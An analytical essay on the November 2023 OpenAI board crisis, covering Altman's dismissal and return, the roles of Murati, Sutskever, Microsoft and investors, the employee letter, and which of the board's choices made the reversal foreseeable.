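Brockman, whom the directors had hoped to keep as president, resigned within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and the researchers Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor left the same night. Over the weekend Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman and said they would resign too. The Friday resignations are the best evidence that some of the staff acted out of loyalty to Altman and Brockman, because Microsoft had not yet offered anyone a job.

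### The investors and the share sale

OpenAI's staff were weeks away from a tender offer in which they could sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and many of them stood to make millions. Thrive Capital, Josh Kushner's venture firm, was leading the deal. Within hours of the dismissal, Thrive put it on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned. "We just immediately went to war," Kushner later said. According to press reports that weekend, the investors Tiger Global and Sequoia Capital were also working for Altman's return.

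None of these firms had a vote, but Thrive was free to decide whether to buy the employees' shares. Even an investor with no opinion about Altman might have paused, since a company that has just lost its chief executive and its head of research may well be worth less than $86 billion. But by suggesting that the purchase depended on Altman's return, Thrive meant that the directors' decision could cost employees money, which they could recover by getting him back.

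### Microsoft's offer

Murati called Nadella and Scott at Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman he was fired, according to court filings reviewed by the technology news site GeekWire. Early reports had said that Microsoft got about a minute's warning. Nobody had consulted either of them. Scott wrote that Murati sounded as if she "had been run over by a truck". Nadella told the jury in 2026 that he had no prior knowledge of the dismissal, Courthouse News reported.

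Microsoft at first publicly accepted the dismissal. In a statement on Friday, it said that it had a long-term agreement with "full access to everything we need" and remained committed "to Mira and the team" (Microsoft, 2023). In private, its leaders saw the dismissal as a quarrel between two men. On Sunday morning, Scott wrote to colleagues that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss, Sam, over a variety of issues", in an email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026).

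By then Microsoft had prepared an alternative. On Saturday evening Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Smith wrote that the paperwork for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., was ready to file when the Washington Secretary of State's office opened on Monday. Microsoft would then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Altman replied "kk." Nadella later confirmed in a deposition Microsoft's estimate that taking in OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. That is about $32 million each for 770 people, although much of it would have gone to founders and senior researchers.

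When the directors chose Shear on Sunday night, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. In the same statement he said he looked forward to getting to know Shear, so Microsoft was also keeping open the option of working with OpenAI under him. Nadella testified that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for them all to join competitors. His account is believable because Microsoft had built its products on OpenAI's models, and running a rival with the same people would have been expensive and slow.

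*OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) credits Nadella with forcing the board to give in by guaranteeing every OpenAI employee a job at Microsoft. This is mostly right, but the revolt started before the guarantee. Employees were resigning on Friday and drafting a letter by Sunday. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, also offered to match the full pay of any OpenAI employee who sent him a CV. Microsoft's offer differed because it let the whole staff leave together and work under Altman.

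Microsoft had some formal power. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, investors had to approve "Major Decisions", including mergers, a dissolution and changes to the company's structure. Approval required a majority by money invested, and Microsoft had put in 85%. The rights that GeekWire lists do not include choosing the chief executive. So Microsoft neither used nor needed its legal rights to reverse the dismissal.

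### Murati changes sides

The directors' plan depended on Murati. She had given Sutskever much of his evidence, she knew the staff, and she was now in charge. But by Toner's account, she would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought this was partly Murati's job, and that she could have begun by telling her team that her own complaints had weighed heavily with the directors. Toner testified that Murati was instead "remarkably passive", waiting to see which side would prevail without realizing that her own support could decide it.

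Murati, whom the board had appointed chief executive, was using the powers of the job to undo the board's decision. During the weekend she had moved to rehire Altman, and when he asked whether D'Angelo knew this, she said yes. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 text messages that she and Altman exchanged over 14 hours from Sunday evening.

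Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to find a new group of directors both sides would accept, but that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo the proposal did not work. Later that night Altman asked Murati whether things were going well or badly. In an exchange that jurors saw in 2026, according to Fortune, she answered, "Directionally very bad. Sam this is very bad." She told him that the directors had explained their reasons to her and wanted a new chief executive that night, "not me". He asked why they had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. She wrote that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

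Field puts the exchange at about 2:30 on Monday morning. That must be Eastern time, because Microsoft's statement naming Shear is dated Sunday.

Murati then put her name first on the employee letter. Early on Monday she texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". She also asked Nadella to say something soon in support of the team so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk).

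She gave her reasons at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免*, reports her saying that she had to act quickly when she realised the decision might be catastrophic for the company, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without her. Her conduct is consistent with this, and with her earlier position that she wanted Altman to manage better, not to leave. Her silence towards the staff is harder to defend, because she was among the few who knew that the directors had a case, while about 770 people had to decide whether they had one.

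### The search for another chief executive

The directors could also keep Altman out by finding someone else to run OpenAI or by handing it to people they trusted more.

The board struggled to find a new chief executive. Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, reportedly turned the job down. On Sunday night Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, accepted and became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. He promised an investigation into the dismissal. Dozens of staff responded to his appointment by announcing that they were resigning. Murati described him to Altman as "rando twitch guy", and he had no history with the company or allies inside it. He spent much of his time as chief executive helping to negotiate his own replacement, and by Tuesday he was talking to the directors about which of them would stay.

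Sutskever testified in his deposition that on Saturday or Sunday the directors also discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the directors and were excited about the idea, but they raised practical obstacles, which Sutskever could not recall. The talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. At the trial, according to the Observer, he said more mildly that he was "not excited".

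Microsoft's approval rights may have been among the obstacles to a merger, which counted as a Major Decision. This is a guess based on the 2019 memo, and no witness has confirmed it. The talks help Altman's supporters argue that the directors were too friendly to Anthropic. They are poor evidence that the board fired Altman to bring about a merger, because they began after the firing, with practical problems unresolved, and collapsed within a day or two. The directors were also running out of people to lead the company, which gave them an obvious reason to listen.

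### The letter

The letter went to the board on Monday 20 November. Its signatories threatened to quit and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned. A common count is 745 of 770 employees, but 凤凰网 reports more than 700 of about 770 and Field reports more than 750. People went on signing after the letter became public, so these counts are probably from different times. They range from 91% to 97% of the staff.

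The directors had expected nothing like it. Sutskever testified that he had thought the staff would not "feel strongly either way".

This example uses invented, round numbers to illustrate the choice a single employee faced. Suppose she can sell her shares in the tender offer for $2 million. If Altman stays out, the sale falls through and her shares are worth $200,000. Moving to Microsoft would make up most of that loss and is worth $1.5 million to her in total. If almost everyone else signs and she does not, strained friendships and an awkward future under a returning boss leave her worse off by the equivalent of $100,000.

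| Her choice | The directors give way | The directors hold out |
|---|---|---|
| She signs | $2.0 million | $1.5 million |
| She does not sign | $1.9 million | $1.4 million |

The employee does better by signing regardless of what the directors do, even if she thinks they were right. Suppose she would pay $5 million to keep Altman out, and her signature raises the chance of his return by a tenth of a percentage point. By her own valuation, signing then costs her $5,000 (0.001 × $5 million), while refusing costs her $100,000.

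Microsoft's offer makes her threat to leave believable. If the directors hold out, she can leave for $1.5 million or stay with $200,000 in shares at a company that is losing its staff. Without the offer, she would gain little by leaving, and the directors could have treated the letter as a bluff by ordinary employees, though not by OpenAI's best researchers, who could have found work anywhere.

The $100,000 penalty in this example exists only once most people have signed. The first few signatories openly defied the directors who controlled the company before many others had joined them, so their signatures are much better evidence of what they believed than the last two hundred.

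So the letter is weak evidence that 745 people had confidence in Altman, though many of them surely did. Money explains fairly well why nearly everyone signed. But the Friday resignations and the "whole horde" came before there was any safe place to go, and they are hard to explain except by loyalty to Altman and Brockman or by anger at how the directors had treated them.

The role of fear is harder to judge. Some people who hesitated to sign received imploring calls and messages from colleagues. Toner said in 2024 that many employees were afraid of retaliation if they didn't support Altman. She had an interest in that explanation, and imploring someone is not threatening them, but the pressure was real enough that the last people to sign can't have done so entirely freely. Many people also simply feared that their company was about to disappear.

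Distrust of the decision probably did the most to spread the revolt beyond Altman's friends. The signatories wrote that the process of removing Altman and Brockman had "jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company". They also objected to the replacement of Murati two days later. An employee could agree with both complaints about the directors' conduct and still think Altman had been dishonest, but nobody had shown the staff any evidence that he had been. If they had seen such evidence, some might have weighed it against their shares and their colleagues and held back.

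On Sunday night Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the letter to the board. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want his "hand on agi". She was wrong that they didn't care, since they gave way within two days. Altman's question suggests that the letter was not a spontaneous petition made without his involvement, though it doesn't show that the signatures were insincere.

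### Sutskever signs

On Friday, Sutskever defended the dismissal at a staff meeting and denied that it was a hostile takeover. By early Monday, he had said publicly that he "deeply regrets" his part in it and was threatening to quit unless the board resigned, according to *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023).

Altman's allies had pressed Sutskever to change his mind, including Brockman's wife, Anna, who pleaded with him at the office to put things right. But Sutskever said under oath that he reversed himself because he expected OpenAI to be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and at trial he called the reversal a "Hail Mary". He recalled a meeting where the executives told the directors that losing the company would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner answered that it would be consistent. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances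 in which she would be right, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no. He also denied worrying about his equity, which was worth roughly $7 billion by 2026. No one can check this denial, but he had voted for the dismissal with the same equity at stake.

He testified that he avoided the internet during the five days and was largely unaware of what was going on, including Microsoft's plan to hire Altman. This is odd because the letter he signed threatened a mass move to Microsoft, so by Monday he must have known roughly what was happening, unless he signed it without reading it.

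With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members. Even after his reversal, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were a majority and could legally have kept Altman out for as long as they liked. But they had lost the only director who worked at OpenAI, and whose opinion of Altman the researchers might have taken seriously. Murati's text to Scott shows how Altman's side interpreted the reversal. She thought the board was close to resigning, and her evidence was "Ilya signed our petition."

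### The settlement

Toner described two remaining options, "Control Z" (undoing the dismissal) or "the company falls apart". She had been willing to consider the second in principle. In practice, it would have moved Altman and the researchers to Microsoft, which had no charitable mission and no controlling non-profit board, so holding out would have protected very little.

The remaining argument was about who would oversee Altman when he came back. On Tuesday 21 November he discussed possible directors by text with Nadella, Scott and Smith. GeekWire later published most of the names, which were blacked out when the messages were first released. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google Cloud. Nadella admitted in court that he had objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

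Altman then proposed Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Smith thought Summers was too risky because he was "so mercurial." Altman wrote that he would accept Summers and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked for Summers's phone number.

Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The board was formally free to do so, and Summers got the seat despite Smith's doubts. But before the deal was done, Altman was asking whether Microsoft would accept the directors of a charity in which it had no vote. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in safety, Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem.

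Under the agreement, Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman rejoined the company, but neither regained his board seat. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, with Taylor as chair and Summers as the third director. The departing directors insisted on an inquiry into the allegations against Altman and wanted a board independent enough to oversee it. But Altman had already suggested, in the message proposing the new board, that Taylor handle the investigation.

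Altman did not get everything he wanted. He had demanded that the directors who fired him resign, but D'Angelo remained. He had reportedly also wanted the board to clear him of wrongdoing, but he returned facing an inquiry and without a board seat. Thrive went ahead with the tender offer, and OpenAI gave employees an extra month to decide whether to sell.

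## Which of the board's own choices made the reversal foreseeable?

Altman came back because Murati, the staff, the investors and Microsoft refused to accept a decision that the directors were entitled to make. The board knew all of them. McCauley and D'Angelo had been directors for five years, long enough to know where OpenAI's money and computers came from. Whether the four directors should have foreseen the reversal depends on what they knew when they signed on Thursday 16 November, and on what they could have learned by asking a question or two.

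When WilmerHale finished its review in March 2024, OpenAI published a summary. The law firm found that the directors acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. They acted on an "abridged timeframe", without notifying key stakeholders in advance, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to reply. They expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that they had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

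Taylor's board commissioned that review, and Altman had wanted Taylor to handle it, so the review's criticism of the old directors needs support from elsewhere. Sutskever provides some. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him in his deposition to assess the process, he said it "was rushed" because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". He was criticising himself as well as the others. D'Angelo had run a company for years, but that is poor preparation for removing another company's chief executive against his will.

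The directors handled the firing badly, but they may still have had a case for it. In *OpenAI #12*, thezvi argues that Altman's conduct merited dismissal and that the directors botched it. He warns that their mistakes distract people from Altman's conduct, because those directors are gone and Altman is still in charge. The warning is fair, but the reversal depended far more on how the directors carried out the firing than on whether it was justified.

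### Screenshots and second-hand reports

Sutskever's memo began when one of the three independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked him during discussions about Altman whether he had screenshots. Most or all of those he collected came from Murati. He wanted to "paint a picture" from many small pieces of evidence, and he drew on Slack messages and personnel documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, which relays The New Yorker's reporting. He sent the memo in a self-deleting email because he feared a leak. The independent directors did not entirely trust him either. They worried that he might be testing their loyalty, as Al-Sibai reports from Hagey's book in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*.

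Sutskever named people in the memo who could have confirmed or corrected it. He suggested that the directors talk to Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, listed Peter Welinder as a witness, and mentioned that Diane Yoon had sat in on meetings between Altman and Murati. He did not talk to Yoon, and as far as he knew, nobody on the board talked to Welinder. He did not know whether anyone had followed up with McGrew and Ryder, and he did not remember the directors discussing interviews with any of these people. He had not asked Jason Kwon about the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo, or Brad Lightcap about the Y Combinator story. When the lawyer asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had "fully believed" what Murati told him, and he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

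The three independent directors had a better case than the memo alone suggests. Toner had spoken to Murati herself. McCauley confirmed six incidents as reasons for the dismissal, and the evidence for at least four of them did not depend on Murati. The directors had lived through the launch of ChatGPT and the deadlock over a safety expert. Toner had found out for herself that the DSB had approved only one GPT-4 enhancement, and McCauley knew what she had and had not said about Toner.

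The memo's weakness therefore mattered more to whether the directors could prove their case to others than to whether they were right. They could not show people the screenshots without exposing Murati, and they had nobody else on record who could describe the same conduct.

The directors could have checked the memo without leaving Altman a vote to use against them. Under the 2016 bylaws, four directors could remove him and Brockman from the board by signing a document, which would have ended his power to remove Toner or D'Angelo. The four could then have put him on leave while an outside law firm interviewed the people Sutskever had named. Half a dozen interviews would have taken days, whereas WilmerHale's later review took three months and covered dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents.

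Altman could have organised a revolt from leave as easily as he did after being fired, with more time to do it, and he probably would have tried. But the directors would have been asking staff to wait for the result of an inquiry, which is easier to accept than a dismissal with no reasons given. Emmett Shear did promise an inquiry when he took over on Sunday night, but by then employees were already drafting their letter.

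### Keeping the plan among four people

Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "just find a way to make them disappear". He did not send it to Brockman either. The four directors kept the plan to themselves until Thursday night, when they told Murati. Sutskever texted Altman that evening to arrange a call, which Altman took to be routine, according to Neuron Makers.

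The board's secrecy is the easiest of its choices to defend. Altman had tried to get D'Angelo off the board in April and Toner in October, and he may have been one vote short of removing her. Al-Sibai relays that Murati had told Toner about Altman once having someone from human resources sit in on his private meetings with her for weeks. He stopped only when Murati agreed to keep some matters from the directors. A director who believed this would have been foolish to warn him. His allies set up a campaign for his return within a day of the firing, and with a week's notice they would have had it ready in advance.

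*OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023) reported governance specialists' reactions while the outcome was still open. Evan Epstein, who directs a business-law centre at UC Law San Francisco, was astonished that the directors had not told their own chair. "Wait a minute, the chairman didn't know?" he asked. But the chair was Brockman, and telling him would have meant telling Altman, so the omission is less damning than it would be at most companies.

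The directors' main mistake about Brockman was to expect him to stay. They removed him as board chair and announced that he would keep his job, according to Fortune (2023). He resigned within hours. He would have reported to Murati, who had complained that he went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. Sutskever had also sent the directors a memo criticising Brockman. They had good reason to think of him as Altman's partner, yet their plan needed him to work quietly for the woman who had helped remove Altman.

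Secrecy also doesn't explain why the four directors were so badly prepared. They had some advisers, since WilmerHale interviewed "advisors to the prior Board". They could have written an explanation in secret and had it ready by noon on Friday.

### A successor who had not agreed to defend the decision

The directors relied on Murati more than on anyone else outside the board. They were counting on her to calm the employees while they looked for a permanent chief executive, according to a passage from Hagey's book quoted in *More details of when Sam Altman was fired by the OpenAI board* (2025). In testimony reported by Field, Toner said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". She called Murati "strikingly unsupportive" and "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her own complaints had counted.

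Toner meant this as a criticism of Murati, but it is a stronger criticism of the directors. If the decision's success depended on one person, they needed her agreement before they signed. They had told her the night before, and she had taken the job, but they had not made sure she would tell 770 people that the dismissal was right.

The directors also had reasons to doubt that Murati had given up on Altman. On 30 September 2022 she had written a list of complaints about his management, which she apparently gave to him. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was creating chaos, and asked him to bring his concerns straight to her so that she didn't hear them from others. People usually write this way to a boss they hope will improve. Her complaints to Toner a year later were harsher, and she made them behind Altman's back, so the directors could have believed that she had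 given up on him. She says she had not, and they could have learned this by asking her directly before the vote.

How much the directors told Murati is disputed. According to thezvi, they did not explain why they had fired Altman when they asked her to replace him. Toner's testimony suggests that Murati at least knew her own conversations with the board had mattered. Both accounts could be true, since Murati knew her own evidence but not what Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo had added to it. By Sunday night the directors had taken her through "all the reasons", as she texted Altman, but by then she was working for his return and they were about to replace her. If she had heard the same explanation on Thursday, she could at least have refused the job, which would have warned the directors before they fired him.

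The best defence of the board for not asking Murati whether she would back a dismissal is that asking would have revealed the plan to someone who worked with Altman every day and had yielded to him before. But the directors took that risk when they told her on Thursday night, and she kept the secret. If they had asked her then for a public commitment and she had refused, they could still have called off the dismissal or looked for someone else. They had no other candidate ready, and did not find Shear until Sunday.

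### The share sale

The directors almost certainly knew about the coming tender offer. OpenAI had been arranging such sales since at least October 2022, when Brockman talked about inviting Patrick Collison, the head of Stripe, to take part in one, according to messages that Heath published. The directors could easily have foreseen that a sudden dismissal might stop the sale, and that several hundred people would then blame the board for losing them the money for a house or an early retirement.

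Waiting until the share sale closed was a worse option than it looks. Thrive Capital would have been buying shares at an $86 billion valuation in a company run by Sam Altman while the directors secretly prepared to remove him. Investors who discover such concealment afterwards sue for fraud, with good reason. It would also have been inconsistent for directors whose complaint about Altman was his lack of candour. Delay would also have given Altman more time to find the vote he needed to remove Toner.

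The board could not have acted much earlier either. Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but the independent directors received his screenshots only that autumn, when investors were already discussing the sale.

The directors could still have planned for it. They could have called Thrive on Friday to explain the firing and ask it to postpone the purchase rather than make it conditional on Altman's return. They could also have told employees that they wanted the sale to go ahead and would reopen it under the new chief executive. Thrive might still have refused to buy, but the directors left it as the only party with anything to tell employees about their money.

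Sutskever may have been a bad judge of how much this mattered to colleagues who were about to sell shares for the first time, because he was willing to risk a large stake of his own. He held about $4 billion in vested shares, a figure Heath derives from Lightcap's estimate that buying out the employees would cost $29 billion with Sutskever's stake and $25 billion without it. He voted for the dismissal anyway and says he was not worried about his equity.

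### Microsoft

Murati called Nadella and Scott only minutes before the board told Altman, so the call was a courtesy at most. Goldman wrote in *How OpenAI so royally screwed up the Sam Altman firing* that a more typical board would have involved Microsoft in the decision, informed employees and worked out a dignified exit with Altman. Goldman thought the directors fired Altman for moving too fast, which later evidence does not support, but his list does not depend on their motive.

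The directors had a decent reason not to involve Microsoft beforehand. Microsoft had no vote, its chief executive worked closely with Altman, and one of the complaints involved its testing of GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval. A board meant to put the mission ahead of investors could hardly ask the largest investor's permission to replace Altman.

The directors' conduct after noon on Friday is harder to defend. Microsoft's first statement was friendly to Murati, and it did not have its new subsidiary ready to hire Altman until Saturday evening. So for about a day, the directors were dealing with a partner that had not yet sided against them. Robertson and Lopatto report from Murati's deposition that Nadella met with the board. Yet he told the court that he never received a clear explanation of the firing and called the episode "amateur city", according to the Observer.

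The directors could have known before the firing how much Microsoft mattered to OpenAI. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models in its own data centres, and under the 2023 agreement it could place up to 20 of its employees at OpenAI, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes. Former director Zilis recalled Nadella saying during the crisis that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". She found this terrifying, but everyone on the board already knew about the contracts behind it. On the Monday after the firing, Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* attributed Microsoft's leverage to OpenAI's constant need for new money, which had grown with every hire and every larger model.

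The four directors could not easily have predicted how Microsoft would use its leverage. It might have frozen payments, lobbied, or waited, but it offered to employ the whole company by Monday, which was much more drastic.

### How the staff would react

Sutskever expected that the employees would not "feel strongly either way". This was a bad forecast, but it had some basis. McCauley testified, according to Piedmont Exedra, that the directors had heard about a "toxic culture" at OpenAI in which others were copying Altman's dishonesty. Sutskever and Murati, two of the company's most senior people, had told them so. If both of them thought that Altman was hurting the company, it was natural to think that others did too.

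The board members were hearing from executives. Altman's alleged habit of setting people against each other hurt those who reported to him, and most of the 770 employees did not. To an engineer two or three levels down, he was the man who had made the company famous and was about to make her rich. Toner and McCauley were part-time directors and often away from the office, so neither was well placed to notice that staff saw him differently than executives did. Sutskever worked in the office and had less excuse for missing this.

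The directors could have assumed that employees would react badly and prepared a speech for them, even though they could hardly have polled the staff on whether to fire the chief executive. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor at Santa Clara University, told MacLellan that announcing the firing on a Friday afternoon left employees without the time or company to take it in. "It just looks fishy," she said. Employees spent the weekend on their phones, and the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup".

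### "Not consistently candid"

WilmerHale concluded that the announcement of 17 November accurately set out the directors' decision and their reasons. But it was a very poor way to begin a public fight.

The directors accused Altman of something close to lying but gave no example. They could have raised less suspicion with a bland statement about new leadership, or answered it by giving specifics. Instead, their statement led people to look for a scandal, and when Reid Hoffman found none, this began to count in Altman's favour. Lightcap made the accusation seem even less serious the day after the announcement, when he described a breakdown in communication in a memo to staff.

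The directors also wrote in the announcement that Altman's departure followed "a deliberative review process" (quoted in Neuron Makers). The four of them had deliberated over some weeks, but employees reading those words would picture interviews and a report. When employees asked to see the results, the board had none to show. WilmerHale found that there had been no "full inquiry", which fits badly with its verdict that the announcement was accurate.

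The directors would have done better to write that Altman told them the joint safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4 when it had approved one. Toner had established this herself, citing it would not have exposed Murati, and readers could easily have understood why it mattered to a board responsible for safety. Altman's ownership of the startup fund would also have been a good example.

The directors had reasons to withhold an example of Altman's conduct. He could have disputed it or called it an honest mistake, and customers might have read any mention of safety reviews as a warning about the product. The directors also wanted to hand OpenAI to Murati intact, and the more serious they made Altman's conduct sound, the more they would have damaged the company.

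### Refusing to explain

The board's failure to explain the firing did more harm than the announcement itself. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the executives gave the board 30 minutes to explain itself or resign, and threatened to quit together if it didn't. The directors did neither. On Sunday they issued a statement that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, again without giving an example. Murati told Nadella that she was not putting her name on it.

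Two months later, the law firm Foley's *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024) still described the reasons for the dismissal as "speculative and vague". Toner gave her first long public account in May 2024, six months after the firing (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

Lawyers routinely advise employers to say little about why they dismissed someone. An accusation of dishonesty can bring a defamation suit, directors have duties of confidentiality, and a hasty explanation can be used as evidence in court. The risk was real, and lawsuits were on people's minds. On Sunday night Altman texted Murati that he was not sure what to do if the directors were "ramped up for crazy lawsuits" against him. Toner told the Wall Street Journal that December that she had faced an "intimidation tactic" meant to make her bring Altman back, and Fortune (2023) repeated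 the charge. A director under that sort of pressure from the company's own side would be careful about what she put in writing.

These are good reasons not to publish the memo, but much weaker reasons not to talk privately with Nadella or the executive team. California's Civil Code protects statements made without malice between people who share an interest in the subject, and the executives who were supposed to carry out the decision probably had as strong an interest as anyone.

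The directors' other reason for not explaining the firing was loyalty to a source. Hagey reports that they felt unable to reveal that Murati had supplied some of the most detailed evidence. Protecting an employee who has complained about her boss is normally right, but thezvi points out that it does not explain why they would keep their reasons from Murati herself. Nor does it explain why they withheld what they knew at first hand. By Friday afternoon they had also made Murati chief executive, which made her anonymity harder to protect, since the staff would naturally look to her for the explanation that only she could release.

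Sutskever had originally wanted secrecy because he feared that Altman would make the discussions disappear if he heard of them. That reason also no longer applied once the directors had signed, because Altman could no longer stop the vote. Hiding the reasons from Altman's friends after that gained the directors only a few days in which he did not have to answer. Murati said in her deposition that the board had not followed a process that could be trusted and had not been transparent. Her criticism is partly self-serving, since she knew more of the evidence than almost anyone, but the staff knew none of it and had good reason to agree with her.

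### Toner's remark about the mission

When the executives warned that OpenAI would not survive without Altman, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever remembered her putting it "even more directly than that".

Toner was right, or at least had a strong argument, based on OpenAI's own documents. In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and help it instead if that project was careful about safety and came close to AGI first. OpenAI had also told investors that the mission came before their money. There could be cases where a charity that exists to make advanced AI go well for everyone should close its own laboratory. Toner did not want that outcome, though. She said in December 2023 that the goal of the firing had been "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission".

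Toner's remark that the company's destruction might be acceptable made some sense as a bargaining move. The employees' threat to quit could work only if the directors cared whether they left, so the natural response was to claim indifference. But that claim had to be believable, and it had to leave employees a reason to stay. The directors did care, and gave way by Tuesday. By then Toner had made her remark to people who had spent years building the company, and Murati was soon telling Altman that the board did not mind if everyone quit.

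Toner could have said that she did not believe the company would collapse, and explained how Murati or someone else would run it. Instead she answered the executives' claim about the mission, which was a tactless mistake. Her critics quote that reply more readily than anything else from that week, so its importance is easy to overrate. The dismissal was in trouble because people were leaving, and they would have left regardless of Toner's views on the mission.

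### Bargaining with Altman while replacing Murati

Over the weekend the directors discussed terms for Altman's return while approaching candidates for his job, and on Sunday night they appointed Shear. Altman reasonably asked Murati why the directors had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back.

The board discussed Altman's return while also appointing a third chief executive in three days, and each policy undermined the other. The directors should not have discussed his return if they could not believe what he told them. If they were willing to have him back on the right terms, the appointment was unlikely to help them get those terms. The staff took the change as further proof of chaos, and they complained in their letter that the directors had replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company".

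The directors could not have kept Murati, because she was trying to rehire Altman. People in a collapsing negotiation often pursue two plans at once because they don't know which will be possible. The four directors also had different views and may each have been pursuing a different plan. They could instead have chosen on Saturday either to appoint an outsider and publish their reasons or to settle terms for Altman's return. By Monday, after the letter and Sutskever's change of sides, they had much less bargaining power.

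### Which warnings were visible beforehand

The table below ranks the board's choices by how much they should have worried a careful person who knew only what the four directors knew at the time. The ranking is a judgement, and the middle rows could change places.

| Choice | What the directors knew or could easily learn | How clearly it pointed to failure |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing Murati without her commitment to defend the decision | She was their main source and had not promised to say so | Very clearly |
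| Preparing no explanation for executives and staff | Everyone would ask why within minutes | Very clearly |
| Leaving Nadella without reasons | OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers | Clearly |
| Expecting Brockman to stay | He was Altman's closest ally, and they had a memo against him | Clearly |
| Acting weeks before the share sale with no plan for it | Staff stood to make millions | Clearly, though waiting was no better |
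| Negotiating with Altman while replacing Murati | The two aims conflicted | Clearly, but the decision was already failing |
| Announcing a lack of candour with no example | They had examples that did not expose Murati | Fairly clearly |
| Interviewing none of the memo's witnesses | Sutskever had supplied the names | Somewhat |
| Expecting indifference from the staff | Their informants were all senior | Somewhat |
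| Toner's remark about the mission | The executives were already hostile | Slightly |
| Keeping the plan secret until the vote | Altman had tried to remove two directors | Hardly at all |

The board's most important choice was to go ahead without making sure of Murati's support. The directors thought they could not use their most detailed evidence without her consent, so they said almost nothing to anyone. Nadella and the staff then had to judge the dismissal by who supported it, and by Sunday Murati, whom the board had named interim chief executive, did not. The best time to find out whether she would consent and stand by the decision was Thursday night, when the directors had not yet told Altman and could still have stopped.

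Some of the causes of the board's defeat look obvious only in hindsight. The board could have expected a sharp reaction from the staff, but few people would have predicted that more than nine in ten would threaten to leave. Boards dismiss founders fairly often without losing the company. There was also no obvious precedent for a partner of Microsoft's size offering to hire an entire laboratory over a weekend.

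Sutskever's change of sides was partly foreseeable. The three directors who voted with him had suspected him of testing their loyalty, and that autumn he had told Altman, at least once, that he supported removing Toner. They had reason to wonder how firm he would be, but they needed a fourth vote, and only he could have provided it.

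## Did Altman come out with more power?

When Altman returned as chief executive on 21 November 2023, he had less formal power than before his dismissal. He no longer sat on the board, so he had no vote on who joined it, and he had accepted an inquiry into his conduct. By March 2024 the inquiry was over and he was a director again. By the end of that year Sutskever and Murati, who had supplied most of the case against him, had left OpenAI.

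| Measure | Before the dismissal | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss him | The non-profit's board, by four votes out of six | The company's board, whose members the non-profit appoints and can replace |
| Who chooses the directors | The directors themselves, split three to three | The non-profit's directors, though shareholders can remove some |
| His board seat | On the only board | On both boards |
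| His direct shares | None | None |
| Staff and investors | Nobody had tested their loyalty | Nearly all staff once threatened to leave for him, and investors value the company about ten times as highly |
| Rivals inside | Sutskever, and at times Murati | Nobody of similar standing has openly opposed him |

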